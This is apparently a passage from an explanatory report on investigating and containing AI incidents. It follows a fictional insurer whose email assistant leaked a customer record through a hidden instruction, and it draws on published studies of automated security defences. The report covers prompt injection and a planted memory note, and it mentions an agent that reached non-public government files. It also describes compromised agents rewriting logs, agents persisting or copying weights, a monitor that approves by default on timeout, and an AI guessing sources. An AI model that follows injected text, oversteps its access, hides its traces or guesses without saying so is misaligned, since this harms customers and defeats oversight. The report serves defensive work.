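How long an organisation should keep records depends on how slowly incidents come to light. Saul advises that retention should cover the organisation's mean time to detect an incident, but this is a low minimum because some incidents will take longer to detect. Goli cites an OpenAI agent that got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the agency concerned, did not hear of it until 10 September, 12 weeks later. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs from high-risk systems, although amendments have delayed these requirements until at least December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short if an attacker plants material gradually. They add that the Act does not specify which details of tool calls, memory writes or delegation the logs must contain.

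The provider holds some of the evidence. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders could see that Copilot's safeguards had missed the instructions but could not determine why, because the safeguards' design was not public.

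A deployer cannot count on the provider having kept a copy either. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of normally having nothing stored. This option protects claimants' privacy but may leave the insurer's own log as the only record. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to log their requests to outside AI services and the responses. The insurer can do this without the provider's help, though it will not learn about changes inside the provider's systems.

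### Evidence that containment or an agent may destroy

Stopping an incident can destroy evidence of its cause. The Coalition for Secure AI's containment measures for a model with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. These steps might remove a planted note along with the evidence of who planted it. The Coalition therefore tells responders to make forensic copies first, including the state of any database the system searches for documents.

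That order is hard to follow when an automated tool suspends an agent within seconds, before an analyst can copy the agent's memory. A run that stops halfway may also leave a tool call without a result. The insurer should therefore send log entries to a separate store as they occur and save the agent's memory at regular intervals. Staff can then copy whatever remains before they restart anything.

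The separate store also protects the evidence from the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did. An agent that can edit files could rewrite a transcript on its own machine. The agent's account should be able to add entries to the store but not change or delete them.

### Using AI to read the evidence

A long night of activity produces thousands of log entries, so investigators will want to use AI to read them. The Coalition for Secure AI supports this but warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools too. The hidden instruction that misled the assistant is now in the evidence, and the model reading it may follow it, perhaps by leaving the attacker's email out of its summary. The Coalition suggests running such tools in an isolated environment. It would also be sensible to prevent them from sending messages or changing records.

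AI readers can also make mistakes when there is no attacker. Yun and colleagues gave two models saved records from an AI agent in the simulated bank. In one case, the agent had paid a bill and cited its source as "in-3", and the models had to say which earlier record this meant. Some evidence packets left out the table that linked such labels to records, and for those packets the correct answer was often that the evidence was insufficient.

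One of the models, Sonnet, named a source anyway in 26 of the 28 cases that required the missing table. These answers were guesses, but 22 were right, so an investigator who checked only whether they were correct would have thought the model reliable. With the table included, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported.

The insurer should therefore save the links between labels and records along with the logs, and require any AI that reads the logs to cite an entry for every finding. A person or a simple program can then check that the entry exists and supports the finding.

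### The insurer's night as a log

The invented insurer kept the records described above. By morning, its investigators have assembled this timeline:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 23:30 | Mail server | Storm claims start to arrive, and the assistant's replies increase with them |
| 02:08:47 | Mail server | A claimant's email arrives with a repair estimate attached; the software opens trace 4471 |
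| 02:08:58 | Prompt log, trace 4471 | Text from the estimate includes a line in white type, which gives another customer's policy number and asks for the record |
| 02:09:06 | Tool log, trace 4471 | The assistant looks up that policy under its own service account and receives the full record |
| 02:09:15 | Raw output, trace 4471 | The model drafts a reply that contains the record |
| 02:09:17 | Tool log and mail server | The assistant sends the reply to the claimant |
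| 02:09:19 | Memory log, trace 4471 | The assistant saves a note that this claimant may receive the other customer's records |
| 02:14 | Security tool | Outbound email exceeds the tool's limit, and the tool suspends the assistant's credentials |
| 02:20 | Incident record | The analyst enters a possible data breach and rates it high |
| 02:35 | Evidence store | The analyst copies the assistant's memory and unfinished runs |
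| 07:45 | Incident record | The model owner finds the white text and changes "adversary" from unknown to yes |

Both of the analyst's explanations at 02:20 were partly right. The storm caused the surge in email, and an attacker's instruction caused one leak during it. The security tool reacted to the surge five minutes after the record leaked, so whether the suspension was right must be judged separately.

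To check for other leaks, the investigators run a script that compares the policy number in every lookup since 23:30 with the policy of the person who wrote in. The only mismatch is the lookup at 02:09:06. The memory log shows that no later run read the planted note before the suspension, but the note is still there and somebody must remove it before the assistant restarts.

The trace identifier also guards against errors caused by clocks on different machines, which Pustozerova and colleagues mention may disagree. If the mail server's clock had been 20 seconds fast, the claimant's email would have appeared to arrive one second after the lookup it caused. An investigator sorting by time alone might have concluded that the assistant acted without any instruction and classified the case as a control incident.

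The log proves that the record went to the claimant's email address, but it doesn't establish who the attacker was. The builder who prepared the estimate could have added the white text, or somebody else could have been using the claimant's mailbox.

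## How is an AI system contained and returned to service?

By 07:45 the invented insurer knows how its assistant leaked a policy record, but the assistant is still suspended and storm claims are piling up. Staff now have to finish containing the incident, remove its cause (eradication) and restore the service. No patch will stop the model from following instructions in an email, so the insurer has to find a way to run the assistant safely despite this main weakness.

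### Containment options, from mildest to strongest

Most of the options below come from the Coalition for Secure AI, which also suggests limiting the rate of requests and blocking particular users.

| Option | What it stops | What it breaks | Evidence it can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs | Attacks that resemble known ones | Genuine messages that look similar | The attacker's message, if the filter deletes it |
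| Hold outputs for review | Harmful messages before they leave | Fast replies; staff must read every draft | The original draft, if a reviewer edits over it |
| Remove tools | The actions those tools perform | Tasks that need the tools | Results of calls still in progress |
| Narrow data access | Disclosure of records outside the new limit | Tasks that need a wider view | The old permission settings, unless somebody saves them |
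| Reset memory | Planted notes that would shape later replies | Useful history, such as a claimant's agreed arrangements | The planted note, its date and its source |
| Quarantine a data source | Further retrieval of poisoned documents | Answers that depend on the source | Little if staff freeze the source, much if they rebuild it |
| Roll back the model or prompt | Faults that a recent change introduced | Services built for the newer version; later fixes | The faulty version and its settings |
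| Revoke credentials | All access through them, including a thief's | Every other service that shares them | Unfinished runs and live sessions |
| Shut down | New activity by the system | The whole service | Anything held only in the machine's working memory |

The order is approximate, because the same step can be more disruptive in one business than in another. At the insurer, even a mild-sounding step such as resetting memory could require a claimant to explain a disability again.

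The milder options each act at a single point, and an attack can get past that point or do damage before reaching it. The insurer could filter out white text, but an attacker could put the same sentence in ordinary black type on page nine of a repair estimate. Holding outputs would have stopped the reply at 02:09:17, but the assistant would still have opened the other customer's record and would probably still have saved the planted note.

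Revoking credentials is more reliable, since it works whatever text the model produces. But organisations are often slow to do it because nobody knows what else depends on a given key. According to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), 64% of the valid secrets (such as passwords and keys) that the security company GitGuardian discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, but even a much lower figure would be worrying. Saul recommends that every credential an AI system uses have a tested revocation procedure that names the person who revokes it and explains how to confirm that the revocation worked.

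Security companies have begun to sell shutdown controls for AI. In November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced an "AI Kill Switch" for quickly controlling access to AI models, and described it as a foundation for coordinated containment of agents. Cutting off the model stops an agent from choosing new actions, but it may not cancel earlier ones. Emails the agent has queued may still be sent, and jobs it has scheduled may still run.

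Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also leave other systems in a bad state. Suppose the assistant marks a claim as answered just before it sends the reply. If a tool suspends the assistant between those two steps, the claimant gets no answer and the claim disappears from the list of open cases.

### How the design affects the choice

The Coalition matches its containment steps to the design of the system. For a plain language model, it suggests checking inputs, filtering content and lowering the temperature, or randomness setting. Lowering the temperature is a doubtful remedy because it makes the most likely continuation even more likely, which helps only if that continuation is harmless. In a simplified case with two possible replies, halving the temperature squares the odds. A harmful reply with a 12% chance would fall to about 2%, but one with a 60% chance would rise to about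 69%.

None of these steps removes a planted note, so for a model with memory, the Coalition suggests clearing the memory and isolating the session. For a model with retrieval, responders quarantine the suspect data source and check what the search returns. For an agent, they disable tools, tighten authorisation and check that it has only the permissions it needs. An agent with retrieval needs a combination of these measures, with particular attention to the interfaces between its parts. The insurer's plan has to cover nearly all of these measures.

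The route of the attack matters too. The Coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection has three branches:

- If the instruction arrived in a user's message, the playbook suspends that user's session and a person reviews the prompt history.
- If it arrived in a retrieved document, software filters the document or removes the malicious content.
- If somebody altered the agent's own configuration, the agent goes offline.

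On the first branch, the insurer would have suspended one claimant's session and kept answering everyone else. But at 02:14 nobody knew which email was responsible, or whether any was. Responders often have to use a strong measure because they lack the information to use a precise one, so good records make milder containment possible.

The order of the playbook's steps is also a weakness. The second branch can remove content before it alerts the SOC, and it records the full details last. An organisation that automated these steps literally might delete the attacker's text before copying it, although under the Coalition's own framework responders should copy evidence before containment. The Coalition's playbook for memory attacks is better in this respect, because analysts receive a snapshot of the memory before anyone deletes an entry.

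### Plans written before deployment

Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so Brennen argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan, written before deployment, for handling the system during the investigation. An off switch alone is a poor plan unless the business can manage without the system for weeks. The hypothetical insurer might plan to have the assistant draft replies for staff to send, keep its memory off, and direct urgent claims to a telephone line.

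Brennen also wants an organisation's response policy to give guidance on "surveillance vs. interdiction", the choice between watching an attacker and stopping them. Watching may reveal what the attacker wants and which other routes they have. But watching on the live system would put claimants' medical histories at risk, so the insurer should watch only on an isolated copy with invented records.

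Saul says that without such plans, Amazon's customers improvise containment during an incident, and the improvised step can do more damage than the attacker. Rolling back a model may break services that depend on it, and isolating the database that an AI system searches may take down production. Saul gives no figures for how often this happens. A plausible explanation is that nobody had worked out beforehand which parts of the business relied on which component.

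The proposed remedy is a containment decision tree for each component. It lists what the component does for the business, the containment options, what the business would lose under each option, and who has the authority to accept that loss. Saul adds that the organisation should work out what it would lose by doing nothing. Incident responders, machine-learning engineers and business owners check the tree together and then rehearse it.

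For a suspected leak by the assistant, the insurer's tree might run as follows:

1. If staff know which email or session is responsible, they suspend that session. Other claimants notice nothing.
2. If they do not know, they hold all outgoing replies and let the assistant keep drafting. Claimants wait longer, and staff have to read each draft.
3. If nobody is free to read drafts, or if the assistant may also be altering records, they suspend its credentials. Claimants receive an automatic acknowledgement with an emergency number.
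4. If activity continues after that, they shut down the machines that run the assistant, and copy the machines' working memory first if there is time.

On a weekday afternoon the second step would often be enough. At 02:14 there was hardly anybody to read the drafts.

### Shutdown and restart in the October 2026 practices

Two of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover containment and recovery. Practice 6, "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity", is in the Respond stage, and Practice 7, "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity", is in the Recover stage.

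Practice 6 depends on work that the agencies classify as preparation. An organisation should write a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and build the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. It also needs mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent. CyberScoop reports that the agencies encourage AI companies to develop "shut down policies", which govern when a model or a test should go offline. The agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to be told the risks before they decide.

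Practice 7 goes beyond ordinary recovery, which aims to restore the system as it was. If an agent has broken through a limit, it could do so again once the old system is restored. The agencies tell organisations to design controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They also want organisations to map and restrict the ways an agent might persist, especially any channel for copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or running the model unmonitored. It makes sense to check all of these again before a restart. In an office, staff would look for scheduled jobs, saved notes and accounts that the agent created.

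The practices mainly concern training and testing, but in a press release of 20 October the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt them. The insurer's leak came from an injection, so it was not a control incident and the practices do not strictly apply. The principle behind practice 7 is still useful to the insurer, which can give the assistant narrower permissions than it had on the night of the leak.

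### Eradication when there is nothing to patch

How an organisation removes the cause of an incident depends on where the cause is. Poisoned data is fairly easy to deal with if the system only retrieves it. Staff delete the document and rebuild the search index, because the index holds a numerical version of each passage (an embedding) that may stay searchable after the file is gone. If the model was trained on the poisoned data, deleting the data does not change the model, so the organisation has to retrain from a trusted starting point or return to a version from before the poisoning.

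A poisoned memory can be hard to clean because one planted note can produce others. If the assistant had read its note at 03:00 and saved a summary of the new conversation, that summary might have repeated the false permission under a later date, with no visible link to the attacker's email. Staff therefore need to follow the memory log forward from the planted note and remove whatever came from it. Under the Coalition's memory playbook, they should delete or relabel the bad entries, and reset or retrain the agent if the attack changed how it plans. The insurer has an easier job because no later run read the note before the suspension.

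The model's susceptibility to injected instructions is the hardest cause to deal with. The Coalition suggests stronger guardrails, revised prompts and output filters, which can make attacks succeed less often but cannot guarantee that they fail. The insurer can still limit what a successful attack achieves. An engineer can give each run a temporary credential for only one claimant's policy, instead of access to every policy record. An injected instruction may still make the model query another claimant's record, but the database will reject the query.

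This repair would not stop someone who has taken over a claimant's mailbox from obtaining that claimant's own record. It also would not stop an injected sentence from making the assistant tell a claimant something false about their cover, because that requires no forbidden lookup. The insurer needs other measures for these cases, such as having staff check any reply that refuses a claim.

Rollback is quick, and it works when a recent change caused the problem and the organisation has a copy from before the change. For example, if yesterday's edit to the system prompt removed a warning about attachments, restoring the previous prompt brings the warning back.

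Rolling back to an older model will not remove a tendency to follow injected instructions if every version has it. The older model may even be more vulnerable, because it lacks whatever resistance the provider has added since. Rollback also fails when the poisoning is older than the saved copy, or when the cause lies outside the model. For example, a restored model may repeat its mistake if it reads the same planted note.

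The insurer can check this before switching. In the earlier example, the email caused a disclosure in six of 50 reruns. If the previous version discloses a record in five of 50, the insurer has no evidence that it is safer, and switching would take up a morning of the staff's time.

### How many clean replays are enough?

The Coalition wants organisations to try to reproduce the attack after a repair, but a few failed attempts are only weak evidence that the repair worked. The insurer can calculate how many attempts it needs.

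Suppose the attack still succeeds with probability *p* each time. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, this becomes 0.99^*n*. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the insurer needs a run of failures so long that a system with a 1% rate would produce it no more than 5% of the time. It therefore needs the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is at most 0.05:

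*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The insurer must therefore replay the attack 299 times without a single success. The same calculation gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with other numbers of clean replays:

| Clean replays | Upper limit on the true success rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A much shorter test can show that the repair had some effect. If the attack originally succeeded 12% of the time, an unchanged system would block it in all 24 replays less than 5% of the time. So 24 clean replays are good evidence of an improvement, but the attack could still succeed more than 10% of the time.

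If the attack succeeds even once in the 299 replays, the insurer should look for the cause, fix it and restart the count. It could instead decide beforehand to tolerate one successful attack, but would then need 473 replays for the same assurance. It should not choose that option after seeing the result, because a second chance after a failed test makes it easier for a bad system to pass.

The calculation assumes that the replays are independent and that nothing changes between them. Staff should restore the same memory before each run so that a note saved in run 3 can't affect run 4. They should also use the settings the assistant will have in service. If they set the temperature to zero for the test, the model may produce nearly the same answer 299 times, which is closer to one trial than to 299.

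The test does not take long. On the night of the leak, the assistant took about 30 seconds to read the email and reply. At that speed, 299 replays take two and a half hours, or 15 minutes if split across ten isolated copies.

An attack success rate below 1% may still be too high. If an email attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who sends the same email 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

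An attacker can also reword the email to find the text that works best, which is a more serious problem because the 299 replays measure the success rate of only one text. Suppose one in every 200 rewordings of the instruction succeeds every time and the rest never do. The original email could fail in all 299 replays, or in 3,000, and an attacker who tried 200 random rewordings would still have a 63% chance of finding one that works. An attacker who learned from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts.

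The insurer could instead test 299 different rewordings, each drawn at random by a program. A clean result would be more useful, because it would put the success rate of that program's rewordings below 1%. It would still provide little evidence about a sentence that a person chose because it had worked on a similar assistant. The Coalition therefore also calls for penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker and change their approach as they learn. No formula gives the number of failed red-team attacks needed to show that a system is safe.

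Another reason to prefer the narrower permission is that an engineer can test it without the model, by requesting another customer's record with the temporary credential and confirming that the database rejects the request. If the database enforces the rule correctly, an attacker cannot get that record by rewording the email.

### Returning the assistant to service

The insurer's staff already have copies of the memory and the unfinished runs, so they first add copies of the email, the estimate and the current permission settings. They then delete the planted note, give the assistant its new temporary credentials and retire the old service account.

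They then replay the email 299 times on an isolated copy with made-up customers. In this invented test, the assistant requests the other customer's record 34 times, and the database refuses every time. The staff record that there were no disclosures, which is the result they wanted. They also record the 34 requests, because these show that the model is about as easy to mislead as before. If an engineer later widens the assistant's database permissions, the leak will come back.

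Before the restart, staff compare the claims marked as answered with the mail server's list of sent replies and reopen any that do not match, because the suspension may have interrupted some runs halfway. They also have to process the emails that arrived during the outage, which may include more from the attacker. A filter first sets aside any attachment with hidden text, and staff then pass the emails to the assistant in small batches.

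The Coalition recommends a phased return, with closer monitoring than usual and leadership approval at the main stages. The insurer uses three:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Read emails, look up the claimant's own policy and draft replies; memory off, staff send everything | 299 consecutive drafts with no wrong disclosure |
| Limited sending | Send routine acknowledgements; staff check and send all other replies | 2,995 consecutive staff-checked drafts with no wrong disclosure |
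| Full service | Send replies, with refusals still going to staff; memory on, using only checked notes | Normal monitoring after a month without a serious fault |

The insurer counts drafts rather than days because a quiet week would prove little. At 400 staff-checked drafts a day, the second stage takes about eight days. If those drafts are typical of later ones, the insurer can then be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would disclose the wrong record. This estimate covers only accidents in ordinary correspondence. The insurer still relies on the permission to protect against a new attack.

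During all three stages, the SOC receives an alert whenever the database denies the assistant's request for a record. A denial may mean only that a claimant mistyped a policy number. The assistant sends no further replies to the claimant's address until somebody has read the email that prompted the request.

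## When should an automated defence act without waiting for a person?

At 02:14 the fictional insurer's security tool suspended the assistant without human approval, because someone had given it permission to do so months earlier. Whoever sets such a permission has to compare the harm an attacker could do while a person decides with the harm of a needless suspension. The formula for this is simple, but the probability that the tool is right is difficult to estimate.

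### How automated defences reach a decision

The simplest defence is a fixed rule, such as "block logins from this address". It compares each event with a known pattern and needs no memory of earlier events. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) points out that people can inspect and test fixed rules more easily than probabilistic decisions.

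A statistical anomaly detector learns what is normal, such as how many emails the assistant usually sends in an hour, and flags large departures from it. It can catch an attack that nobody has described before, but it will also flag a surge in genuine claims after a storm, because that is just as unusual.

Fixed attack patterns and detectors that learn normal behaviour can each swamp a security operations centre (SOC) with false alarms when used alone. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared several methods in a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A set of 29 fixed patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Detectors that had learned normal behaviour found 56%, with 317 false alarms a day. Another method combined weak signals into a risk score for each person, device or service. Signals that fired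 often counted for less, the score halved every six hours, and the software raised an alert only when the score passed a set level. With rules tuned to the network, this method found 63% of the attacks, with 11 false alarms a day.

Software can respond to an alert by running a scripted playbook, which might gather related events, send a suspicious file for analysis and request permission for a block. Response platforms did this long before today's language models, according to *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian trade press.

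A script follows a fixed procedure, whereas a language-model agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. If it finds an unfamiliar program on a laptop, it may look up where the program came from and then check whether the laptop's owner has logged in elsewhere. This flexibility takes time, and in Canale's tests a model needed 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert, while a fixed pattern took about a microsecond per event. It therefore makes sense to give the model only the alerts that faster methods have already selected.

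Commercial products combine these methods. Microsoft says its Defender software correlates signals from email, devices and accounts and can isolate a device or disable an account while an attack is in progress. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an AI agent that acts by itself to contain high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts.

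Automated systems can also reverse each other's actions. Microsoft warns that a routine job that ensures every active employee has a working account may reactivate an account that the defence has just disabled.

### Defences around an AI agent

An AI agent gives defenders extra places to intervene. A filter can check the prompt before it reaches the model and block text that looks like an injection. A second check can run after the model has requested a tool but before the software carries out the request. Microsoft Defender offers this second check for agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. If Defender classifies a prompt as suspicious, it blocks the tool call, notifies the user and raises an alert. At the insurer, such a check could have stopped the lookup at 02:09:06, whereas the suspension at 02:14 came almost five minutes after the record had left.

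Copilot Studio can also send an agent's planned actions to an outside monitoring system, which has one second to respond. According to Microsoft, if no answer arrives in time, the agent proceeds as if the action had been approved. This prevents a slow monitor from halting the business, but it leaves the agent unchecked whenever the monitor is overloaded. The insurer might accept that risk for a routine lookup, but the assistant should not email a policy record unless the monitor has approved it.

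The same kind of check can stop an agent that exceeds its limits even when no attacker is involved. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, replaces a person's approval of each step. Anthropic wants to prevent mistakes such as an agent deleting branches of a shared code repository because it misread an instruction. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode was now the default for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

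### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Suppose the insurer's assistant handles 100,000 sessions a month, each an exchange with one claimant, and 10 of them are malicious. The tool catches nine of the attacks (90%) and wrongly flags about 100 of the harmless sessions (0.1%). Its precision is still only about 8%, because just nine of the roughly 109 sessions it flags are attacks.

The cause is the low base rate, which is the share of sessions that are malicious. Even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms across almost 100,000 harmless sessions. To reach a precision of 50% while still catching nine attacks, the tool could wrongly flag only nine harmless sessions a month, or about one in 11,000.

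Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit Axelsson with formalising this problem as the base-rate fallacy. They also cite measurements from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research with false-positive rates near 99%, but also industry reports that put the share of false alerts much lower, at 40–45%. An organisation cannot assume that any of these figures applies to it, because precision depends on its own traffic as well as on the tool.

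The tool's precision can also change with the share of sessions that are malicious, even if the tool stays the same. If only one of next month's 100,000 sessions is malicious, the tool's expected precision will be below 1%.

### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged session is an attack, *C* the cost of acting against a harmless session, and *L* the loss that a correct action averts. If the tool acts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it does nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. Acting is cheaper when

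(1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the same formula for a milder decision, whether to escalate or close an alert. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold for escalating is a 1/11 probability of attack, or about 9%. The common assumption that a tool should be more likely right than wrong before it acts is correct only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

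Suppose a needless suspension costs the insurer $2,000 in delayed claims and staff time. The table shows the result of suspending the assistant on all 109 flags, for two values of *L*.

| | *L* = $100,000 | *L* = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Loss averted by 9 correct suspensions | $900,000 | $180,000 |
| Cost of 100 needless suspensions | $200,000 | $200,000 |
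| Monthly result | $700,000 gain | $20,000 loss |

The insurer should let the tool act at once in the first case, even though more than nine in ten suspensions will be mistakes. In the second case, it should ask a person.

The same attack could produce both values, because *L* is only the loss that acting now prevents compared with what would otherwise happen. If nobody will look at the alert until morning, an immediate suspension may prevent nearly all of the damage. If an analyst can look within a few minutes, it prevents only the damage done in those minutes. The insurer could reasonably let the tool suspend the assistant at night and require approval during the day.

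Asking a person to review each flag also costs money. In the second case, automatic suspension is $20,000 worse over 109 flags, so asking is the better choice only if each review costs less than about $183. Asking also offers no protection if nobody reads the alert. Antipov cites a February 2026 survey by Vectra AI in which organisations reported almost 3,000 alerts a day and left 63% of them unaddressed, though Vectra sells detection tools, so the figures may be high.

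One assumption of the formula is that *p* is a true probability, but many detectors produce scores that are not. A score of 0.3 is calibrated if about 30% of the sessions with that score are attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir correct the raw scores before applying the threshold. The insurer can check its tool by grouping past flags by score and counting the attacks in each group.

The formula also assumes stable costs. If a suspension during a storm costs $20,000 instead of $2,000, the threshold for an *L* of $100,000 rises from 2% to about 17%. And it treats ten losses of $100,000 as equal to one loss of $1 million, which is wrong for an insurer that could not survive the larger loss.

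Error rates can also drift. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of data and set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but in two of the next eleven months the actual rate was 0.35% and 0.62%. At 0.62%, the insurer's tool would wrongly flag about 620 sessions a month instead of 100. Its precision would fall to 1.4%, and automatic suspension would lose $340,000 a month even with the higher value of *L*. Automatic suspension breaks even at 450 false flags a month, so the insurer should withdraw the permission well before the count reaches that level.

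### Better evidence for each flag

The 8% figure is an average over all flags, some of which have much stronger evidence behind them. Suppose a separate filter also found hidden instructions in 20 of the 109 flagged sessions, and seven of those 20 were attacks. Precision is then 35% for this group and 2.2% for the other 89 flags, which contain two attacks. With *L* at $20,000, suspending the assistant only for the first group gains $114,000, whereas suspending it for every flag loses money.

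An AI agent could provide such evidence by investigating each flag first. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent from their employer, Amazon Web Services, on 794 simulated cases based on real incident patterns. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless alerts. Attacks made up 60% of these cases, but only nine of the insurer's 109 flags. If the agent were equally accurate on the insurer's flags, it would keep almost all of the attacks and about 27 false alarms, so precision would rise from 8% to about 25%. That is enough to justify automatic suspension even at the lower value of *L*, provided the agent finishes investigating before the attack is complete.

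### How often AI triage dismisses real attacks

Other studies report worse results. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded data from a four-day attack and had language-model agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. It tested five common designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

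Many of the errors came from searches that returned nothing. When none of an agent's searches found a record, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But an empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Having the agent review its own decision did not help. In one design, the agent corrected 25 wrong decisions on review but changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones.

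Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision and a third agent judges it. The system also required stricter evidence to dismiss an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This is a large improvement on the same data, but those alerts may be unusually easy to sort. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones in the sample. Somebody who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules, without using AI, and missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts.

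Canale found that language models removed about 90% of the false alarms they were given, but also left 31–44% of the detected attacks without any alert. The results improved when fixed rules limited which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it was at least 90% confident. Under these rules, Google's Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day over three simulated periods without missing any of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. In three new periods, it missed four of 23. The complete system found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used in tuning, so these rules do more to limit the model's mistakes than to improve detection.

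An automated defence also acts when it closes an alert, and organisations may allow this too readily because it interrupts nothing. Microsoft's phishing agent closes reported emails that it considers harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that the agent recognised around 80% of malicious emails in Microsoft's internal measurements, and that about 12% of reported emails in a sample from live operations were malicious. Together, these vendor figures imply that the agent would close about 24 malicious emails for every 1,000 reports. Bono's trial, with 167 analysts, used 93 emails on which the agent happened to make no mistakes, and added artificial errors to study how people responded.

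### How often automated containment hits the wrong target

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four language models the power to isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Each model handled 40 simulated incidents that began with a phishing email. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but often acted against harmless targets too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of the incidents, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. Each model checked trusted evidence about the target before at most 55% of its actions. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages are dated. The distinction between finding an attacker and leaving harmless targets alone still matters, because these models would have scored well on a test of detection alone.

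Microsoft reports a very different figure for Defender's automatic containment, a precision of 99% or higher on production data. At 99% precision, acting automatically does more good than harm on average unless a false action causes more than 99 times the harm that a correct one prevents. But the figure is Microsoft's own, for detectors it selected for high precision, and precision does not measure how many attacks they miss.

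The error rates of Claude Code's classifier vary with the cases used to test it. gu-log (2026) reproduces Anthropic's own results, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overreaching. In a later Anthropic test, which Hyrax summarises, it blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. However, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, in which the classifier missed 81% of the overreaching actions and blocked about 20% of the permitted ones.

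Few studies test these tools in working SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues found production or field evidence in only a small subset of the 87 core studies they reviewed. The insurer therefore needs its own measurements, and it can get them the way Microsoft does, by running new detectors in an audit mode before general release. For a month, the insurer's tool would record the actions it would have taken, but not take them.

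A month of data may not be enough to decide, though. Nine attacks among 109 flags give a 95% confidence interval for precision of roughly 4% to 15%. The whole interval is well above the 2% threshold for acting at night, so that decision is fairly safe. The 9% daytime threshold lies inside the interval, so the insurer would need several more months of data to know whether automatic suspension is worthwhile during the day.

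### Speed against provocation

The strongest reason to act without approval is that attackers now use AI agents too. *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026) reports that attackers use AI to speed up reconnaissance and coordinate parts of an attack. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (November 2026) warns that autonomous AI lets attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities at machine speed. Microsoft sells the remedy it proposes, but others have shown that such attacks have become cheap. Barnes cites a January 2026 experiment by Heelan in which AI agents produced more than 40 working exploits for about $30–50 of computing.

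Even a simple attack can be too fast for a person to stop. At the insurer, the leak came 30 seconds after the email arrived, and an analyst might need that long just to open the alert.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists conditions that favour acting without approval, including that staff can reverse the action, there is an independent check of known quality, there is too little time for a competent review, and the attacker benefits from delay. It adds that people who must approve too many actions tend to approve them without thinking, so requiring human approval can be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

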